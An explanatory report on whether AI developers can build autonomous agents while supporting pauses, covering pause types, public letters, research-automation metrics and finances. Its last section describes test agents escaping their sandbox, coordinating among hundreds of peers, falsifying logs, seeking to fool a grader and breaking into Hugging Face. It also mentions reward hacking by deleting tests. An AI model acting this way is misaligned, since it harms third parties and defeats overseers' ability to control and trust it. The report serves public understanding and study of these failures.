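# Building autonomous AI agents while supporting pauses: can frontier developers do both?

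## What would it mean to build AI agents and support pausing them?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools, such as a code editor, a web browser or an email account, with little or no human approval of each step. Frontier developers are the companies whose models are among the most capable yet built, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are building agents that work for longer and do more of the research behind new AI. In 2026 some of them also delayed training, withheld models and asked for a way to slow the whole field. Whether a company can coherently do both depends a good deal on what it proposes to stop, and people have used "pause" to mean very different things.

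### How an agent works

A chatbot takes a message and returns a reply, and the person who reads it decides what happens next. An agent usually runs on the same kind of model, but inside a program that turns the model's output into actions.

Suppose an engineer at an online shop gives an AI a routine job: "Some customers can't pay with their saved cards. Find the cause and fix it." A chatbot would list likely causes. An agent writes a command that searches the shop's code for the payment page. The program running the model executes the command and gives the result back to the model as text. The model then writes another command to open the log of failed payments and finds that every failure involves a card with an old date format. The agent rewrites three lines of code and runs the shop's automated tests. One test fails, so it corrects its change and runs the tests again. It then submits the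 fix with a short summary. The engineer may not have looked at any of this work until the summary arrived.

The agent could read the payment log only because someone had given it an account with access, and it could have used that account for other things. The engineer also relied on the tests instead of their own judgement. If the agent had deleted the failing test without telling the engineer, the screen would have shown the same row of passes.

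### Where a developer can stop

Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing some training and some releases, but that "neither is stopping." Both can be true because development has several stages, and pausing one doesn't stop the others.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. A developer that pauses at this stage does not create a more capable base model. Anthropic did this in autumn 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the main purpose was to gain time for alignment, which means getting a model to pursue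 what its developers intend, and for securing the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model. The delay did not affect the models Anthropic already offered, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Smaller-scale internal research also continued, according to *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (Business Today).

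Developers train agents mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for results. At this stage, a model can also learn to cheat, for example by deleting a test that its code fails. Fortune (2026) described this problem, which researchers call reward hacking, as a model earning rewards in ways its trainers did not intend, by cheating or by doing something harmful. OpenAI and Anthropic both named their RL environments as one source of their agents' misbehaviour in 2026. Pausing RL keeps new models from learning either agent skills or bad habits, so for agents it probably matters more than an equally long delay in pretraining. It does not affect models that have already finished RL.

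Testing is an odder thing to halt, because developers test models to find out what is dangerous. But tests carry their own risks. Axios reported that the Anthropic models involved in the company's incidents were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test, and that in one case an outside firm's misconfigured test environment gave a model internet access. Halting such tests removes those risks, but it also cuts off the evidence that would justify halting anything else. If staff keep using the model in the meantime, they will know less about it than if testing had continued.

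Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. Pauses at this stage are most directly relevant to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. After the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic has adopted a much narrower measure, an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier" before staff apply it to research on making future models more capable. Staff can use the new model for safety work as soon as the company approves it for internal use, and the rule does not stop them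 from using older models for capability research during the wait.

Withholding a public release keeps a model away from customers, including those who would misuse it. Anthropic delayed the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI*, reported that the company had held back internal launches as well as commercial ones, and that Amodei acknowledged "costly delays". The distinction matters a lot for RSI, because if a company withholds a model only from the public, its own researchers can keep using it to build the successor, and outsiders see less of that work.

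None of these measures would affect the agent already working in the online shop. To stop it, someone has to change its permissions by revoking its account, cutting its internet access, or requiring a person to approve each action. Part of this can be automated. OpenAI introduced monitoring designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause that activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Fortune reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool. Changing permissions is the fastest kind of pause and the narrowest, because it leaves the model and every other agent running on it intact.

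### Pause, pacing and conditional pause

A pause is a halt to a specified activity, for a set time or until a condition is met. Its meaning depends mostly on which activity stops. For example, Anthropic paused pretraining, which is much narrower than pausing AI development.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Axios called pacing the "more anodyne term", and it is easier to agree to than a halt, but harder to check. An inspector can in principle see whether a training run has stopped, but checking whether a developer is going slower than it otherwise would requires an agreed measure of speed.

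A developer that supports a conditional pause may promise to stop when a stated trigger occurs, or only if its rivals verifiably stop too. Anthropic has taken both positions. The original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models' abilities outgrew its safety procedures. PC Gamer reported that version 3.0 removed that commitment in 2026. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that by June of that year Anthropic was saying it would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. A company can keep the first kind of promise alone, but if every developer makes its pause depend on the others, they can all wait for each other indefinitely without breaking a promise.

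### Three public calls

The first widely noticed call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market, and suggested the amount of computation used in training as a rough measure of a system's power.

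More than 1,100 people had signed the letter calling for a pause when Kahn (2023) reported its launch, and the total later reached 31,810. Early signatories included two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, so building AI while supporting a pause is not new. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that the campaign had not secured a hiatus in work on the most ambitious systems. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, said that executives had not halted because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", though he had not expected them to stop.

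Amodei now argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents, which left researchers little to study. He compares it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. His argument is fair for alignment research but weaker against the rest of the 2023 proposal, since outside audits and government oversight also take time to build, and that work could have started before there were working agents.

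In October 2025 the same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. AFP counted more than 700 signatories at the launch (*Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, 2025), and the institute's website later showed 134,015. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

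Signatories disagreed about what the statement meant. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in comments that Hardin (2026) collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Under either interpretation, the statement applies to AI above a certain level of ability. A developer could accept it and keep selling agents below that level, provided it could tell where the level was.

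Calls from inside the industry followed in June 2026, when Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Its co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that his situation was like being in a car with a gas pedal and no brake, as Quartz (2026) reported. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

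The Next Web, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, gave the number of signatories on the first day, and Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an early count by company, with percentages based on LinkedIn's staff numbers:

| Employer | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
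| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These are small minorities, but they include senior people. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text, and Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

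Signing shows little more than support for having the option to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Leo Gao of OpenAI also signed, but wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. The vague wording let people with either view sign, which Mowshowitz thought was the right tradeoff. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, thought the text was "softpedaling". He doubted that more security measures and oversight, two of the things the signatories wanted time for, would help against machines that improve themselves.

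### Three separate questions

Under the definitions above, a developer can build AI agents and support a pause without contradicting itself, as long as it does not promise both to continue and to halt the same activity under the same conditions. For example, it can build agents now while supporting a halt to pretraining after some trigger, or a slowdown that binds everyone. Amodei comes closest to such a contradiction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and announces the six-week delay. These positions are consistent if he is rejecting a general halt. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never says whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.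 Without that answer, it is hard to know how far his support for slowing down goes.

A developer's promise to stop should be judged by evidence about the company. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Anthropic is also reportedly moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety and security work, which would be expensive. There is still the larger promise to stop if safe AI looked impossible, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognise that moment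 and act on it.

A sincere and consistent developer might still not reduce the risk enough. Amodei has written that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is about a ninth of one year. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and perhaps it is for a single competitor. But a rival a few months behind can use those six weeks to catch up, which limits what the delay can achieve. As Axios described it in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, everyone may be safer if all laboratories slow down together, but any laboratory that slows alone risks defeat.

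## What do the developers' plans for agents commit them to?

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an automated, intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI says it reached the first goal on time. Anthropic has published measurements of how much of its own research its Claude models now do, and those numbers rose steeply in 2026.

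A goal like Altman's commits a company to little. OpenAI could miss the March 2028 deadline, or drop the goal for safety reasons, without breaking a contract. Changing course is harder financially, because both companies have raised and spent money on the expectation that agents will keep improving.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared that goal reached on 6 September. The automated AI researcher due by March 2028 would work under human supervision to advance alignment and deep learning, the technique behind today's models. The post gives no task length or success rate for this system, so OpenAI will have a lot of room to decide whether it has succeeded.

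The intern still needs a lot of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention, and only a minimal share of the agents' output was high-level planning. People still choose what to study and decide which results to pursue.

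According to the post, by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that this equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread across parallel agents and their subagents. The figure counts running time, so four agents that each spend two hours failing to fix the same bug add up to one agent-workday. Researchers did run more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then.

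OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach full RSI, meaning AI that builds its successors with no human involvement, and that it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. It also argues that an automated AI researcher could do safety research. If so, halting work on the agent would also delay some of the safety research that the halt was supposed to make time for. But this argument depends on the agent being reliable, and an agent that needs to be paused for misbehaving is a poor candidate for doing safety research unsupervised.

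### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), has the larger set of figures. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because the figure measures lines of code without accounting for their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower, partly because the evaluation organisation METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

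Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

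In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic measured how much each attempt closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

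Anthropic sees the largest remaining gap between Claude and its researchers in choosing goals. To test a small piece of this, it found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another Claude model judge whose next step was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic had picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement, which makes winning easier. In 127 other moments when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the comparisons.

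In September, Anthropic combined measures of many kinds of work into an index. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes. The scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has six levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL1 and AL2 | Less than at AL3, starting with assistance |
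| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no human involved |

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AL5 system would find a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it without a person.

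According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Anthropic was therefore using its own model to rate how much work its models do, although it plans to have outside evaluators check its key metrics. A quarter of the work by this count also need not produce a quarter of the progress, because the other three quarters could hold back everything else if it includes deciding which experiments are worth running.

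Clark's forecast goes further than either company's published results. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he saw a more than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about automating their own research than their main rivals have. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, a position paper by researchers at Meta, favours people and AI developing future AI together. In his newsletter, Clark wondered whether the researchers were grasping for "a world that is unlikely to exist". Google's and xAI's plans are less clear, as neither company has a widely reported deadline or index of its own. Google does have a direct interest in Anthropic's plans, since it owns part of the company.

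### One agent as product and research tool

A developer can sell more when its agents can do useful work for longer. The agent in the online shop read the code, the payment log and two rounds of test results before it submitted its fix. NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?* explains that Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the volume of information its models process. The shop would therefore pay for each of those steps. A chatbot that answered with a list of likely causes would have earned Anthropic much less.

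Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models for coding, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. Anthropic's own researchers also use Claude Code to investigate failed training runs and plan experiments. OpenAI's researchers use its coding agent, Codex. By mid-August, the median researcher there was using more than $600 of agent work a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

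Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a financial version of the same loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the AI more capable. They think it is self-evident that this already happens inside individual AI companies, even if AI has not yet changed growth in the wider economy.

As a result, a pause in training agents sets back both a developer's sales and its research. If OpenAI halts RL on its next coding agent, it delays a product it could sell and slows the researchers who would have used that agent to build the next one. Other kinds of pause mainly affect one or the other, since withholding a finished model from the public reduces sales and keeping it from the company's own staff slows research.

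### METR's time horizon

Both companies' numbers come from their own records. The best-known outside measure of agents is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person minutes to many hours. It then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

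Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven months in the earlier trend, and says that if this continues, models could by 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks. A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs an employer would hand over unsupervised, but the trend looks the same when METR requires 80%.

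The measure estimates the task length at which a model starts to fail half the time, so it stops working when too few tasks are long enough for the model to fail. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range of METR's tasks. METR could say only that the model's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. It could hardly distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100. New tasks are expensive to make because somebody has to establish how long each would take a skilled person, and some would now have to last for weeks.

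This is a serious loss for anyone trying to decide when to slow down. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls the time horizon his favourite single benchmark because it aims to test the coding and AI research skills most relevant to a feedback loop. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project also consider it the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. When Todd checked whether early 2026 had broken the trend, Opus 4.6 was slightly above the line at 50% success but well within the margin of error. The model that followed has only a lower limit for its time horizon, so the chart cannot show whether progress has sped up since.

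### Is AI making AI progress faster?

Agents clearly do much more of the work than they did a year ago. It is less clear whether this makes models improve faster, because the remaining work may limit the pace. When Anthropic began producing more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues separate two claims that people often conflate: that AI can do all the research humans now do, and that AI progress will accelerate itself. The first could be true without the second, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no more people or chips.

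Their basic model has two quantities. The first is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. The second is the ability of the AI itself. Better algorithms make the AI more capable, and a more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Progress becomes self-sustaining when

**a + (b × c) > 1**

where each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. In this formula, *a* is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of new improvements, *b* is the effect of AI ability on that rate, and *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI ability. If the total is below one, growth slows down unless the developer keeps adding researchers or computing power. Historical estimates for industries from farming to semiconductors put *a* well below one, because ideas get harder to find.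 So everything depends on whether AI's help, *b × c*, can make up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on a common scale. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported productivity gains among AI engineers suggest that each point has added around 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, 9% compounds to about 2.4 times the original productivity, and 15% to about four times. The gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out reaching 15% soon. But if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's research suggests they can, the true gain is lower than 9%.

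Below this threshold, a limit on new chips or researchers would slow progress over time. Above it, progress could keep accelerating despite the limit, so a pause would have to restrict the use of AI in research itself.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.7 times by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold, but they differ so much that neither is much use for predicting a date. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that agents can still automate only short pieces of the research process, which fits the interventions OpenAI recorded. He also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress.

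Some of the gains may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if code already gets half of the possible performance from a chip, further work can at most double it. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress could surge and then stall when other parts of the process fail to keep up. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up looks like this kind of work, since Claude could time each version and test it against fixed checks. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated but find that each step costs more than the one before.

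Naam's claim about the lack of acceleration has since become harder to defend. In September, Anthropic held that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's progress. By November, according to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, it had acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. A METR report on Anthropic, quoted by Noahpinion, found an acceleration in late 2025 that faster growth in training computation could not explain. METR guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace did double and METR's guess applies to the same period, AI alone raised the pace by about 80%, slightly short of a doubling.

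Outsiders can't check much of this because METR worked from private data and Anthropic's internal capability index. Woodhouse concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). But the definition in *When AI builds itself* requires a system to design and develop its successor autonomously, and a company that works faster while people still choose the research doesn't meet it. The evidence suggests that Anthropic has sped up and that AI is a large cause, but it doesn't yet show a loop that could keep accelerating by itself.

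### Revenue, chips and shareholders

Even without a self-sustaining loop, agents have made Anthropic grow very fast. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026) and about $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone (Israel National News, *From record IPO to market surge*). By 31 October, annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month (Mint, *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*).

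To keep this going, the company spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing power in the first half of the year and about $5 billion more in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss of $567 million. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put the computing commitments the company has announced at more than $180 billion, or over two years of revenue at October's rate. A developer that pauses still has to pay for fixed commitments like these, though it can use the chips for something else, such as serving customers. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has called training and running the models "a really big upfront cost", as R&D World reported. The same article gives Goldman Sachs's estimate that capital spending on AI across the whole industry will total around $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031.

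On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list as a company in its own right, on the Nasdaq. The initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private share sale raised another $26 billion. The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Several sell the chips or computing power that Anthropic needs, so they profit from its growth as suppliers as well as shareholders. Google holds around 13% of Anthropic and Amazon nearly 15%, and both also compete with it.

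The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that Anthropic's market value at the end of the first day was about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares still to be issued, such as employees' stock options. Even $1.3 trillion is about 16 times October's annualised revenue, so investors were mostly paying for future growth. Goldman Sachs's analysts don't expect positive annual free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, until 2030. A long pause in training could therefore sharply reduce the share price even if every existing customer stayed. The founders, who together own about 10% of the company, and thousands of employees would lose money along with other shareholders.

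The listing also makes a short pause easier to afford. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the public offering, enough to survive a delay that would ruin a smaller company. Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that the stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Anthropic had warned investors in the prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it, so investors had some notice that safety might interfere with growth. The company had submitted its draft listing papers on 1 June, three days before *When AI builds itself* called for the option of a pause, and Fortune (2026) noted the close timing.

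OpenAI may go public as early as 2027 and is reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to a Reuters source cited by The Paypers, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI declined to comment. If the listing and the research goal both go to plan, OpenAI will have public shareholders by March 2028, when its automated AI researcher is due, and would have to explain to them any decision to hold that system back.

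## What have agents done outside their instructions?

In July 2026, during a test, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model led the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the model to keep working on hard problems for days and share the work with other agents, as an automated researcher would have to do. Soon after the break-in, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents in their own tests had also targeted real people and organisations.

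In nearly all of these cases, the testers had switched off safeguards that the agents' public versions have, and several of the tests were faulty. People therefore disagree about whether the incidents are evidence of a dangerous tendency in the agents or mostly of poor testing by developers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software security flaws. In each task, an agent has to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of secret text called a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.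 They were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw, and no model had solved 198 of the tasks in OpenAI's testing. An agent with a large budget of computing time could spend days on one of these tasks.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplies agents with software packages. Four days later another agent left a note in the same service asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and others started to leave notes too. By 26 May agents had used the service to get onto the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this. On 27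 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

The agents' traffic then overloaded the service, which went down on 4 July. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. The company blocked the routes they had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood how significant the messages were.

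### How the agents worked together

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour, written by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They traced the main message board to one agent that had concluded its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same package service, and left a request for help there. Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing to each other. Roughly 1,200 eventually took part, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

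One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often delegated parts of the work. The agents built shared tools, set up personal mailboxes, and agreed on words for reserving a resource or vetoing a plan. After some cases of mistaken identity, a few began signing their messages cryptographically. The coordination didn't always work well. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none answered.

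Some agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments to get useful information for the other agents, even though this would probably make them fail their own task. When one hesitated, another pointed out that its score was already lost and that the result would save "hundreds".

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score, because OpenAI's automated grader did not check how they had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected such a check, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search, as they hoped to find records of earlier test runs there that would show how the grader worked.

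Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It could assign an agent more than one motive, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications.

### The damage, and how OpenAI found out

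Between 10 and 13 July, the agents worked their way further into Hugging Face's systems, first using login credentials that people had left exposed online and then exploiting flaws in the systems themselves. They ran code on 41 production servers and gained administrator-level access to one group of machines. They took more credentials, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. They also changed the code in one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

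The attack could have been much worse with that level of access. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

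On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached its data. On 19 July an alert about strange activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to investigate. On 20 July, twelve days after the agents got out, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

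On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI running on a different unreleased model found security keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

### What the agents knew

The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the exploit was out of scope but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another kept attacking but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a compromised account. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

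At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% faked some of the output in those records, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The agents were nearly always trying to deceive the automated grader. Both OpenAI and the outside investigators found little sign that agents tried to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that learns to fool a grader has learned much of what it would need to fool a person.

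These findings have some weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues worked unpaid at OpenAI for six days, and the company could remove non-public information from what they published. They had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

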